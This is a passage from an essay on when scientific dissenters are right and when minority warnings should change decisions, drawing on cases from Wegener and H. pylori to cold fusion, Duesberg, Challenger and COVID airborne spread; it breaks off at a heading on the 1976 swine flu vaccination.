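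Hallgren and colleagues conclude that models of science need pluralist agents, because a monist agent has no way to report which theory it favours. That is a good reason to include such agents in a model of how scientists in a field change their minds, but weaker evidence that real scientists should keep pursuing unpopular theories. The programmers supplied both theories, neither could disappear, and agents didn't choose their own experiments, so the simulations could not test what a field loses by abandoning a theory. The four well-informed agents were also right, and if they had been mistaken, their confidence could have spread in the same way.

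### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

An organisation that values dissent could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues tested this approach in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Each group discussed a problem, and one member defended a minority position, either sincerely or because the experimenters had assigned the role. When the role was assigned, the other members either knew that the advocate agreed with the position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's view. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions than advocates did in any of these three conditions. Apparently, people find an argument less stimulating when they know it was assigned, even if they also know that the advocate believes it.

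More ideas do not necessarily lead to a better decision, but two German experiments studied how groups decide. In one, described in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one had disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look mainly for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate.

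In the other experiment, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group had to combine it all to see which candidate was best. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences succeeded more often, even when nobody had initially preferred the best candidate, and more often still when somebody had. This is some of the most direct evidence that a mistaken dissenter can help a group reach the truth. However, the groups had all the information they needed, and researchers facing an unsolved problem usually do not.

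### Manufactured dissent

A sincere and competent dissenter can also be paid by a company that wants the public to stay unsure. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." The industry had been paying for research since the 1950s, and some of the scientists it supported did honest work.

A company can mislead people without faking any results. Suppose that half of all people develop a cough each winter, but 60 percent of those who use the company's product do. The company can afford to study 1,000 users. If it runs ten studies of 100 people, each has only about a 3 percent chance of finding a rate of 50 percent or less, so probably none will. If it runs a hundred studies of ten people, about 37 will find no increase. It can publish those 37 and leave the rest unpublished.

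A field that limited communication to protect unpopular ideas could make itself easier to manipulate. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some agents simply try to win the others over to their view. Well-connected networks do better in that model, presumably because honest results reach more people.

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner try to say when dissent harms the pursuit of knowledge in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015). Scientists can lose years answering baseless objections, and attacks on them may make them avoid a subject or understate their findings. Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful in this sense if four conditions all hold:

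- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research violates established standards;
- the research tries to spare producers the cost of needless restrictions at the price of more danger to the public;
- the producers and the people in danger are mostly different people.

The tobacco industry's campaign fits these conditions well, at least where its research was shoddy. Semmelweis does not fit them, because if he had been wrong, doctors who followed his advice would have lost only the time they spent washing their hands. Many others who warn of a danger don't fit them either, because they reject a consensus that something is safe, and if they are wrong, the losses often fall on producers.

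Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has found a reliable way to identify harmful dissent. Checking whether dissenters violate scientific standards is unreliable because scientists disagree about what those standards require, and a dissenter may be right that the standards themselves are bad. Judging dissent by its consequences is also unreliable, because how severe a consequence is, and how much danger the public should accept to avoid needless restrictions, are partly questions of value. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also fear that efforts to suppress bad dissent would discourage good dissent and do little for people who distrust scientists for other reasons.

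These objections are strong against using the four conditions to decide who may publish or speak. They are weaker against using the conditions to decide whose work deserves public money, since funders already turn down most proposals. Some protections don't require judging the dissenter. If the company in the example had to register all hundred studies before running them, readers would know that 63 results were missing.

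## Scientific dissenters who were right and who were wrong

The dispute between Lewis and Yudkowsky depends partly on how often dissenters are right and whether anyone can identify the right ones at the time. Past scientific disputes offer evidence on both questions.

### An audit of ten mavericks

Lists of scientists who were ridiculed by their colleagues but later proved right circulate widely online. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, checks the first ten entries on Bill Beatty's popular list.

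Alexander accepted two entries outright. Astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about electrically charged gas in space for about thirty years, and geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for decades for arguing that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington State. Alexander gave two more half a point each. Arthur Eddington attacked the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar in 1935, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly took Chandrasekhar's side. Ernst Chladni's theory of meteorites was disbelieved at first but well regarded within ten years.

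The other six scored nothing. Svante Arrhenius's examiners doubted his thesis on charged atoms, but the leading chemist Wilhelm Ostwald travelled to Sweden to recruit him. Robert Bakker, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, had learned the idea from his professor at Yale. Alexander found no sign that scientists had called the television pioneer John Logie Baird a swindler or that physicists had bitterly opposed Christian Doppler. By the list's own account, nobody ridiculed the inventors of the transistor, or Francis Crick and James Watson; their superiors had only told them to drop the work.

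That makes three out of ten. Alexander estimates that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

Beatty published a reply, and a reader who recommended it in the comments picked out two corrections. The ten names were the first alphabetically, not the list's top ten, and Alexander had confused the Doppler effect for sound with the effect for light. An experiment confirmed the effect for sound in 1845, but astronomers did not observe the effect for light until 1868, so Doppler may deserve a point. Another reader thought Chandrasekhar deserved none. The score could therefore reasonably be anywhere from two and a half to four. The alphabetical order helps the audit, because a scientist's initial has nothing to do with how good the story is.

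Alexander also thought he was defying science by worrying that many published results could not be reproduced, until he saw a poll in *Nature* in which 90 percent of scientists called the problem a crisis. He admits that his trust in consensus is in danger of becoming unfalsifiable, because he can praise scientists when they correct an error and call a critic a crackpot when nobody in the field agrees with the critic.

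### Why nobody knows the base rate

Everyone on Beatty's list was supposed to have been right, so the audit can't show how often dissenters are right. A book about scientists who suffered for being right, which the science journalist Matt Kaplan summarises in *The Greatest “I Told You So” Moments in History*, has the same limitation.

Suppose that 1,000 competent scientists reject a consensus, and 20 of them are right. Historians remember 12 of those 20, but only 10 of the 980 who were wrong. More than half of the remembered dissenters were then right, compared with 2 percent of all of them. In odds,

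remembered odds = true odds × (chance of remembering a right dissenter / chance of remembering a wrong one).

In this example, a dissenter who was right is about 59 times as likely to be remembered as one who was wrong. Nobody knows the real ratio, so we can't use history books to calculate the odds that a dissenter is right.

A few writers have collected examples of dissenters who were wrong. According to Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*, the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan gathered hundreds of "paradoxers", people whose views differed from general opinion, including some mainstream figures. The web page *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists* lists scientists' beliefs since 1900 that most of their contemporaries thought misguided and that never caught on. It deliberately omits beliefs that proved true, so it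 has the opposite bias to Beatty's list.

The rate also depends on who counts as a dissenter. In *Scientific Dissent*, Ernest Hook points out that every new scientific claim starts as a minority view. Dissenters succeed very often if everyone who makes a new claim counts, but almost never if every amateur who writes to a physics department does. Restricting the count to qualified people still leaves a large and varied group. For *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, Campanario and Martin (2004) contacted dozens of well-qualified physicists and astronomers who reject theories such as relativity or the big bang. Only a few had come under attack, probably because most were too obscure to seem threatening, and historians are unlikely to remember the rest.

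Some dissenters who were right may never have won acceptance, and they would be counted as failures. Some errors may also have lasted for decades before anyone challenged them. One of Alexander's readers asked how long psychologists had been publishing unreliable results before the critics arrived. Measuring the time from a dissenter's first paper to acceptance leaves out the years before anyone objected.

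A researcher could estimate how often dissenters are right by taking every paper from one year that contradicted the textbooks, including the forgotten ones, and checking whether each claim held up. Without such a study, a base rate like the 1 in 50 used earlier is a guess. Individual cases can still help show how the dissenters who were right differed from those who were wrong.

### Continental drift

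In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and their rocks contain fossils of the same freshwater reptile, *Mesosaurus*, which could hardly have swum the Atlantic. Glaciers had also left traces in places that are now tropical.

Wegener's explanation of the movement was much weaker. He suggested tidal forces and a force from the Earth's rotation, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too small. Wegener also relied on faulty measurements that had Greenland moving away from Europe by several metres a year, when the true figure is a couple of centimetres. He had some allies, including the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, but most geologists were unconvinced when he died in 1930.

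New evidence came from magnetism. Some rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed. In the 1950s geophysicists found that the records from Europe and North America agreed only if the Atlantic had once been closed. In the 1960s others found matching magnetic stripes on either side of underwater ridges, where new sea floor forms and spreads outwards. Most earth scientists had changed their minds by the end of that decade. The Davidson Institute, an Israeli science-education organisation, dates the theory's acceptance to twenty years after Wegener's death, but the magnetic work was only beginning then.

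Geologists in the 1920s had good reasons to reject Wegener's proposed mechanism for continental drift, but much weaker reasons to dismiss his fossil evidence. They could have believed that the continents moved without knowing why, just as doctors could have adopted Semmelweis's handwashing without accepting his theory.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began noticing curved bacteria in samples of stomach lining. He and a physician, Barry Marshall, tried to grow them. Laboratory staff threw out the first 34 cultures when nothing appeared within 48 hours. According to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, they left the 35th alone over a five-day Easter holiday in 1982, and it grew colonies of the species now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

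Marshall and Warren described the bacterium in the *Lancet* in 1983. They found it in every patient they studied who had an ulcer of the duodenum, just below the stomach. *Delayed Gratification*, an account of the dispute, reports that microbiologists began looking for the bacterium while many specialists in stomach disease scoffed. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall came across as a zealot and called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

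The sceptics also had evidence. Science-Based Medicine points out that reducing stomach acid healed more than 90 percent of ulcers, compared with about 30 percent for a placebo. The bacteria might have settled in tissue that acid had already damaged. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer.

A better test was to kill the bacteria and see whether the ulcers stayed away. Researchers first had to find drugs that worked, then follow patients for about a year. In a trial that Marshall and his colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned in 21 percent of patients cleared of the bacterium and 84 percent of those who still had it. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, ulcers returned in 8 percent of patients given antibiotics and 86 percent of those given a placebo. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics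 in 1994.

Judging by these dates, medical opinion changed about as fast as the trials warranted. The panel met six years after the first substantial trial and a year after one of the most convincing. Hook also argues that the early scepticism was appropriate until later work supported the theory.

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958, before Marshall and Warren's work. He later claimed near-perfect results in 30,000 patients. In 1967 he asked the Greek government to test the treatment on 50 patients and give another 50 the usual treatment. It refused, and the next year the Athens Medical Association fined him. He died in 1980. The medical community accepted antibiotics for ulcers 36 years after he treated his first patients.

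Science-Based Medicine concedes that Lykoudis was probably right, but argues that nobody at the time could have told him from a quack. He had never seen or grown the bacterium, and he relied on testimonials, as promoters of useless cancer cures do. This explains why doctors did not believe him, but it was a poor reason to refuse a trial of 100 patients, which was the way to find out whether he was right.

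### Quasicrystals

In April 1982 the Israeli scientist Dan Shechtman, working at a US government laboratory, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. Sharp spots in the resulting pattern showed that the atoms were well ordered, as in a crystal. But the pattern looked the same after a tenth of a turn, which was impossible for a crystal according to textbooks.

Textbooks contained a proof that no crystal could look the same after a tenth of a turn. Scientists at the time defined a crystal as an arrangement of atoms that repeats regularly, like the squares of a chessboard. If turning such an arrangement through an angle θ leaves it unchanged, then 2 cos θ must be a whole number. That allows a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but not a tenth, because 2 cos 36° is about 1.618. The proof was valid, but it applied only to arrangements that repeat,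 and the atoms in Shechtman's sample followed an orderly pattern that never repeats exactly.

The obvious alternative explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and imitate a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman looked for twins in very small regions of the alloy and found none. After a rejection, he and three colleagues published their findings in November 1984. Within weeks two theorists published a mathematical model that produced the same kind of pattern, and other laboratories soon made similar alloys.

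Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and Peace, led the opposition to quasicrystals. The Davidson Institute quotes him as saying, "There are no quasicrystals, but there are quasi-scientists". He also published alternative explanations based on twinning. Some crystallographers held out because the samples were too small for X-ray images, which they trusted more than electron patterns. By 1987 researchers had grown larger samples, and X-ray images showed the same symmetry. Most of the remaining sceptics then accepted the finding, but Pauling never did. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

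### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They reported that the jar gave off more heat than the electricity could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

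Each fusion of two deuterium nuclei releases about 3.65 million electronvolts on average, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, about half of which should release a neutron. Physicists quickly saw that this much radiation would have killed anyone who worked next to the jar for long, yet Fleischmann and Pons were in good health.

Many laboratories tried the experiment, even though the chemists had given too few details for anyone to copy it exactly. Hook recounts that nearly all failed, and that most of those that reported success later withdrew their claims. One group discovered that its neutron detector was reacting to heat. In November 1989 a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence of fusion. Fleischmann and Pons retreated from some of their radiation data but maintained that the heat was real, and a small community still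 publishes on the subject.

In 2015 Google began paying about thirty researchers to re-examine cold fusion. They reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of it. They had not ruled it out under all conditions, because it was hard to fill the metal with as much hydrogen as the theory's supporters thought necessary. In 2025 one of the groups fired a beam of deuterium at palladium and reported that filling the metal with deuterium by electrolysis increased the rate of ordinary fusion by about 15 percent. The device used vastly more energy than it released. The work did not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, but it was useful even though the researchers had little reason to believe the idea they were testing.

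### Peter Duesberg and AIDS

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, was an authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS mainly on recreational drugs, and then also on other substances, including the drugs doctors used to treat it.

Duesberg's theory had trouble explaining people who caught AIDS from donated blood. Hook notes that cases among people receiving transfusions fell suddenly after blood banks began screening for HIV. Duesberg suggested that the clotting products haemophiliacs inject could damage the immune system without any virus. In a 1995 *Nature* paper, Sarah Darby and colleagues tested this with records of British patients. Among those with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 died each year before 1985. In the following years, the rate stayed at 8 for patients without HIV, who also used clotting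 products, but reached 81 in 1,000 among infected patients by the early 1990s.

South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, put Duesberg on an advisory panel in 2000, and the government delayed providing drugs against HIV. Scientific American's *Dissent in Science Is Essential--up to a Point* reports that the health minister recommended beetroot, lemon juice and garlic, and gives an estimate that the government's policies caused more than 300,000 deaths. The economist Nicoli Nattrass, whom Hook cites, estimated that 343,000 deaths would have been prevented if the whole country had supplied the drugs as fast as the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy.

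Hook blames Duesberg's advice for these deaths, though Mbeki and his ministers made the decisions and had other advisers. The case also shows that scientists may still listen to a dissenter after a disastrous mistake. Duesberg stayed at Berkeley and in the National Academy of Sciences, and his theory that cancer begins with changes in the number of chromosomes received respectful attention.

### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

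Pauling, who was so sure that Shechtman was wrong, was by then a dissenter himself. From 1970 he recommended large doses of vitamin C against colds, and later against cancer. In 1976 he and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 terminally ill cancer patients who took vitamin C had lived, on average, more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients in the hospital's records. But they had not assigned patients to the two groups at random, so the treated patients might have been healthier to begin with.

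The Mayo Clinic randomly assigned patients to receive vitamin C or a placebo, and reported in 1979 that the vitamin made no difference. Pauling objected that most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, which could have weakened their immune systems. The clinic therefore ran a second trial on patients who had never had chemotherapy, and in 1985 again reported no benefit. Pauling then objected that the doctors had stopped the vitamin too early. He kept recommending vitamin C until he died in 1994.

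Some researchers have since tested vitamin C alongside chemotherapy by injecting it into a vein, which produces much higher blood levels than tablets do. Their results are mixed and do not support the tablets that Pauling recommended. Taking vitamin C regularly shortens colds slightly but does not prevent them in most people.

### How the six cases compare

| Case | Credentials | Mechanism offered | Replication by others | Response to contrary evidence | Time to resolution |
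|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener | Meteorologist, outside geology | Forces far too weak | Independent support only from the 1950s | Kept adding evidence, but also kept bad measurements | Over 50 years |
| Marshall and Warren | Hospital pathologist and trainee physician | Infection | Bacterium found widely within a few years; trials followed | Ran trials | 11 years from first publication |
| Shechtman | Established materials scientist | None at first; a model soon after publication | Within months of publication | Tested the twinning explanation | About 5 years from discovery |
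| Fleischmann and Pons | Leading electrochemists | Fusion without the expected radiation | Mostly failed; most successes withdrawn | Retreated on radiation, insisted on heat | Months for most physicists |
| Duesberg | Member of the National Academy of Sciences | Drugs and other toxins | Studies of patients contradicted it | Blamed further substances | Most specialists never accepted it; strong test by 1995 |
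| Pauling | Two Nobel Prizes | Stronger resistance to disease | Two randomised trials found no benefit | Found a new objection to each trial | 9 years for cancer |

Credentials do not help distinguish the dissenters who were right from those who were wrong, and those who were wrong had better credentials. Hook mentions two other eminent scientists who went wrong in the same way: Kary Mullis, a Nobel laureate who doubted that HIV causes AIDS, and Luc Montagnier, who won the prize for discovering HIV and later claimed that DNA diluted until none was left gave off electromagnetic signals. Scientific American's *The Danger for Scientists of Keeping an Open Mind* recounts that Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, also believed in phrenology and attended séances. These examples do not show that eminence makes people less reliable, because an obscure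 chemist who recommended vitamin C for cancer would not have attracted the attention of the Mayo Clinic or historians.

Hook blames several of the failures on scientists making claims outside their expertise. Pauling had no training in medicine, and Fleischmann was a chemist making a claim about nuclear physics. But Wegener and Marshall were right, even though Wegener was a meteorologist and Marshall had barely begun to specialise.

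Ridicule does not separate the groups either, and neither does persistence, since all of these scientists held their views for years. A plausible mechanism is a weak guide, because Wegener's was wrong and Duesberg's sounded reasonable enough until researchers checked it against patients.

Replication is a better guide to which dissenters were right. Other laboratories could find Marshall's bacterium and make Shechtman's alloys, while most of those that tried cold fusion saw nothing. Better tests also strengthened the evidence for the correct claims and weakened it for the wrong ones. Larger crystals gave clearer evidence of the forbidden symmetry, and better trials made the benefit of antibiotics more obvious. Cold fusion became harder to find with better calorimeters and neutron detectors, and the apparent benefit of vitamin C vanished once doctors assigned patients at random.

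The dissenters also differed, though less clearly, in how they responded to unfavorable evidence. Marshall and Shechtman ran tests that could have proved them wrong, whereas Duesberg and Pauling mostly explained away other people's results. But Pauling's objection to the first Mayo trial was reasonable, and the clinic took it seriously enough to run another. It began to look like an excuse only when the second trial also failed and he raised a new objection.

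Wegener was right that continents move, but someone judging dissenters by replication and mechanism in 1930 might well have put him with the failures. His proposed mechanism was faulty, his estimate of the continents' speed was wrong, and no decisive evidence had yet confirmed that they moved.

### Whether anyone could have told at the time

All of these comparisons benefit from hindsight. Moore, Freeman and colleagues tried to remove it in *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* (2026). Their program takes summaries of medical papers from a chosen period and has a language model rate, from 0 to 100, which of two hypotheses they support better. It repeats this with different samples of papers to measure how much the score varies.

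For ulcers, the program mostly favoured psychological stress over bacteria before 1984, but from 1987 onwards it scored bacteria at 75 or more, seven years before the panel's verdict. It also favoured the virus that causes cervical cancer about 12 years before official acceptance. It never favoured the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, so it was not simply favouring new ideas. A simpler method, which measured how often ulcers appeared in the same papers as each supposed cause, did not favour bacteria until 2001. An onlooker who read the evidence would have identified the right dissenters much sooner than one who waited for supporting papers to accumulate.

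The test is less fair than it looks because the language model had already learned how every dispute ended. That knowledge could have made it too quick to accept the first papers supporting the right answer. Moore and colleagues argue that it relied on the papers instead, because it favoured the wrong virus for cervical cancer in 1975, but hardly anyone was writing about the right virus then. The researchers also chose the pairs of hypotheses after the disputes had ended, and in the real dispute over ulcers the main rival to bacteria was acid.

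Hook doubts that scientists should try to spot such ideas early. He borrows the molecular biologist Gunther Stent's term "premature" for a claim that cannot be connected to accepted knowledge by a simple series of logical steps. Scientists may reasonably ignore such claims until different kinds of evidence support them, since otherwise they would be overwhelmed by bad ideas. The chemist Michael Polanyi even thought his colleagues had been right to reject an early theory of his that later proved correct.

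The philosopher Laura Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, takes the opposite view, arguing that scientists first dismissed many celebrated theories as fringe and that this intolerance delayed important research. Her examples can't show how many bad theories scientists would have to tolerate for each good one, but they do show that ignoring an idea can set research back.

Hook's example of Ida Noddack shows how ignoring a dissenter can delay a discovery. In 1934 Enrico Fermi thought he had made new elements by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Noddack, a German chemist, suggested that he might have split the nucleus. Physicists ignored her, and chemists in Berlin did not find the fragments until the end of 1938. Hook makes a good case that the physicists were entitled to doubt her. His case for ignoring her is weaker, because chemists could have looked for the fragments without believing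 they would find any.

### How little six cases can prove

Patterns in so few cases can easily arise by chance. Suppose three of the six dissenters share a feature that has nothing to do with being right. There are 20 possible groups of three, and two of them would make the feature look like a perfect predictor: the three who were right and the three who were wrong. The chance of such a pattern is therefore 1 in 10. Someone who examines five independent features of this kind has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one that appears to predict perfectly who was right.

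Hindsight also affects the judgements in the table. Marshall's decision to drink the bacteria looks brave because he was right. If ulcers had turned out to have nothing to do with infection, the same decision would now look like a crank's, and historians might cite it as a warning sign.

These cases give only modest support even to replication as a sign that a dissenter is right. Other laboratories solidly confirmed two of the three successes within a few years, and none of the failures. Laplace's rule of succession, a cautious way to turn such small counts into probabilities, adds one imaginary replicated case and one imaginary unreplicated case to each group. The probability of early replication is then 3/5 when a dissenter is right and 1/5 when the dissenter is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the base rate of dissenters being right is 1 in 50, early replication would raise the probability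 to only about 6 percent. Replication deserves much more weight than these counts suggest, because chance and faulty equipment seldom produce the same false result in several laboratories, as long as the laboratories are more independent than the French physicists who confirmed N-rays.

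## When a minority warning of danger should change what is done

A 6 percent chance that a dissenter is right is far too low to justify accepting the dissenter's theory, but it may be high enough to justify postponing a rocket launch. Geologists could wait decades for better evidence about continental drift, whereas launch managers who are warned that a rocket may explode tomorrow have to decide whether to postpone before anyone knows if the warning is true.

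The two mistakes also differ greatly in the harm they do. Postponing a safe launch wastes time and money, while going ahead with a dangerous one can kill the crew. Price (2023) concludes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was criticising an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as fearmongering.

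### The cost threshold

Suppose that a precaution costs C, that the harm would cause a loss L, and that the precaution would avert a share r of that loss. If the harm has probability p, the expected cost of doing nothing is pL. The expected cost of taking the precaution is C + p(1 − r)L, because people pay C for certain and may still suffer the rest of the loss. The precaution is worth taking when

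C + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C / (rL).

If C is 1, L is 100 and r is 0.5, the threshold is 2 percent. Meteorologists have long used this rule, with r equal to 1, to decide, for example, whether to protect against a frost. At the dam, keeping the reservoir low costs $500,000 and a failure would cost $400 million. Even if the lower water level averted only half of the loss, the threshold would be 0.25 percent, well below the manager's estimate of 1 percent.

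A warning can therefore change a decision even if it is very probably wrong. Suppose people should act when the chance that a danger is real exceeds 2 percent. They put that chance at 0.5 percent, then receive a warning based on evidence that is five times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. The chance rises to about 2.5 percent, so they should act, although there are still 39 chances in 40 that nothing will happen. If they had started at 0.1 percent, the same warning would have raised the chance to only about 0.5 percent, and they should not act.

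The probability in the rule should reflect all the available evidence, including what the majority thinks. C has to include any harm the precaution does, and comparing money with lives requires a value judgement. The rule treats a certain loss of 1 as equal to a 1 percent chance of losing 100, but people who could not recover from the larger loss may reasonably want a lower threshold for acting.

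The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the harm a mistake could do should also affect how much evidence scientists demand before they accept a hypothesis. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Rudner's defenders have failed to answer two objections. One is that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities, not to accept or reject hypotheses. The other is that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to do with deciding what to believe. The threshold for action keeps the two separate, because a larger possible loss changes only how probable the danger must be before people act.

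### Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber-like O-rings, the second as a backup. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at the next morning's launch of the shuttle Challenger. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers six months earlier that a failed seal could kill a crew. After the 53°F launch he had found soot "just like coal" between the O-rings, covering 110 degrees of one joint's circumference, compared with 30 to 40 degrees of greyer soot after a launch at 75°F. The soot meant that hot gas had got past the first ring. In flight, an O-ring had to seal in a fraction of a second. Boisjoly's colleague Arnie Thompson had squeezed one between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in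 contact with both plates, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

Some evidence weighed against the warning. Gas had leaked at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Four boosters had fired on the ground without leaks when their O-rings were at 47 to 50°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, also had two tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint.

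In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes what followed. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation, and Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again, until a senior manager told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

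Lund testified that NASA had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and Thiokol could not. The reversal meant that delaying the launch required near certainty of disaster, when a small probability would normally have been enough. Allan McDonald, another Thiokol engineer, told the Rogers Commission that the data were not conclusive but showed "things going in the wrong direction", which would have justified a delay under the usual standard. The officials with final authority never heard the engineers' objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts.

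Boisjoly was not a lone dissenter among the people who knew the seals best. According to his testimony, no Thiokol engineer spoke in favour of launching. Hardy's advisers at NASA, however, agreed with his reading of the data.

People later disagreed about how strong the engineers' evidence was. Edward Tufte, an expert on data display, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that they could have stopped the launch with one good graph. O-rings had been damaged on seven of the 23 earlier flights with usable records, including all four launches below 65°F but only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among those seven was 1 in 253.

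But the engineers did not have these figures. They had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two of the flights with damage, and in September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the other launch temperatures but did not receive them. Tufte's graph also mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. The complete record was strong evidence of danger, but the part the engineers had seen was much weaker evidence.

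*Synthetic Priors* (2026) uses the complete record to estimate an 87 or 99 percent chance, depending on the starting assumptions, that at least one O-ring would fail at 31°F. "Fail" here includes the kind of damage that seven earlier flights had survived. Statisticians have put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F. On those figures, waiting for a warmer day would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. The delay would have been worthwhile unless it cost more than 11 percent of the value of a shuttle and seven lives.

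Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had already flown 24 times under the existing rules. That record was weak evidence of safety. Price recounts that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a disaster is 79 percent, so the record was less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'.

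### The airborne spread of COVID-19

In July 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) thought that COVID-19 spread mainly through contact and through larger droplets, which soon fall to the ground. It recognised a risk of airborne spread only in some health care settings, as The New Daily (2020) reported. That month 239 scientists from 32 countries asked health authorities to recognise that people could also catch the disease from tiny droplets floating in indoor air.

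*It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Milton and Morawska, 2020) made the case that the virus could spread through the air. Researchers had found its genetic material in airborne droplets smaller than 5 micrometres, and it could stay infectious in droplets of that size. This evidence showed that airborne infection was plausible, but it did not show how many people caught the disease that way. The WHO replied that airborne infection was possible but that the evidence was not "definitive", according to Health24.

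The signatories were a minority challenging official advice, but there were many of them and they had relevant knowledge. QUT's *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020) lists specialists in virology, medicine, aerosol physics and building engineering among them. As with the physicists and explosives specialists in Drexler's example, an outsider had to decide whose expertise fitted the question, because doctors know more about infections but physicists know more about how long a droplet stays in the air.

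According to the BMJ, some of the WHO's advisers worried that poorer countries would have to redesign ventilation systems, and that hospitals might need special filters and ultraviolet lamps, diverting money from treatment. Lidia Morawska, who organised the appeal, answered that the first step was to open windows.

The advisers and Morawska could both have been right, because the threshold for acting depends on the precaution. Wanting definitive evidence was reasonable before rebuilding hospitals, but not before advising people to let in fresh air. Suppose that an outbreak spread through the air would cost a hospital $200,000. If opening windows costs $500 in extra heating and averts a quarter of the loss, it is worth doing when the chance of such an outbreak exceeds 1 percent. If filters and lamps cost $40,000 and avert half of the loss, the threshold is 40 percent. A hospital that put the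 chance at 10 percent should have opened its windows but not installed the filters and lamps.

By April 2021, scientists thought COVID-19 spread mainly through the air, according to *A guideline to limit indoor airborne transmission of COVID-19* (Bazant and Bush, 2021). *The Impact of Heating, Ventilation, and Air-Conditioning Design Features* reports that public health advice came to treat airborne spread as important and to recommend more ventilation. By early February 2022, the WHO had counted more than 5.6 million deaths from the disease. Nobody knows how many of those deaths earlier advice about ventilation would have prevented.

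### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

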